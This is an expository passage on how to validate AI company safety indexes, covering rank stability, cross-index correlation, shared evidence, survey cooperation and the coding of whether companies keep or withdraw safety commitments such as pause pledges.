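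The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* ranked xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fourth to eighth, with scores from 1.17 down to 0.98. A single band would have suited scores this close. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Alibaba Cloud had risen from eighth to sixth even though its score had fallen to 0.87, so someone who saw only the ranks would have wrongly concluded that it had improved.

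### Checking scores against outside evidence

A stable ranking may still measure the wrong thing, so scorers also need evidence from outside the index, such as a comparison with other measures of the same construct. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have six companies in common, and the rank correlation between their totals is about 0.8. That suggests some overlap despite the disagreement over Meta, but with only six companies, the correlation would have to be above about 0.89 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

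Agreement is weaker evidence when indexes share material. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another domain. An error in that material could affect both the AI Safety Index and its source, making them agree. The scoring is separate, however. The AI Safety Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-, while SaferAI ranked Meta higher. The reviewers read newer versions of both frameworks, so this small difference might come from changes in the documents.

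Scores can also reflect how much a company cooperates. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the AI Safety Index's survey, and they took the first five places. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers more evidence to credit. But cooperation may not fully explain these companies' scores, just as it may not for companies that write their own reports for the Transparency Index.

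Other indexes measure something so different that strong agreement with a transparency score would be surprising. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could build a model that does this well and publish almost nothing about it. A low correlation between this index and a transparency score would be a reason not to use the transparency score to predict how models behave, but it would not discredit the score as a measure of transparency.

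Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that sustainability ratings contain useful information even though they are noisy, especially about the relationship between the ratings and stock returns. They oppose making all agencies use one standard, because that would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. For the same reason, AI scorers should not change an index just to make it agree with another.

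A more direct way to test a score for commitments is to check whether companies keep them. Such a test also has to account for dates. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card as an example of poor follow-through. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and xAI did not finalize its framework until August, so a coder should check the promise against the draft that existed in July.

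One case can't validate or discredit a whole index. A scorer could list every checkable promise that has come due at each company and code it as kept, kept late, broken or "cannot tell". If companies with high scores keep their promises no more often than the others, the index is a poor guide to practice. The scorer should also publish how many promises each company made, because a company that promises only to "consider" things will rarely break a promise.

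The list needs a separate code for promises that a company withdraws before they come due. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The AI Safety Index reports that its four highest-ranked companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Coding such pledges as "not broken" would make the companies look more reliable than they are.

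Scorers may soon have better evidence of what developers do in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors publish their findings, scorers could compare their own codes with those findings, field by field.
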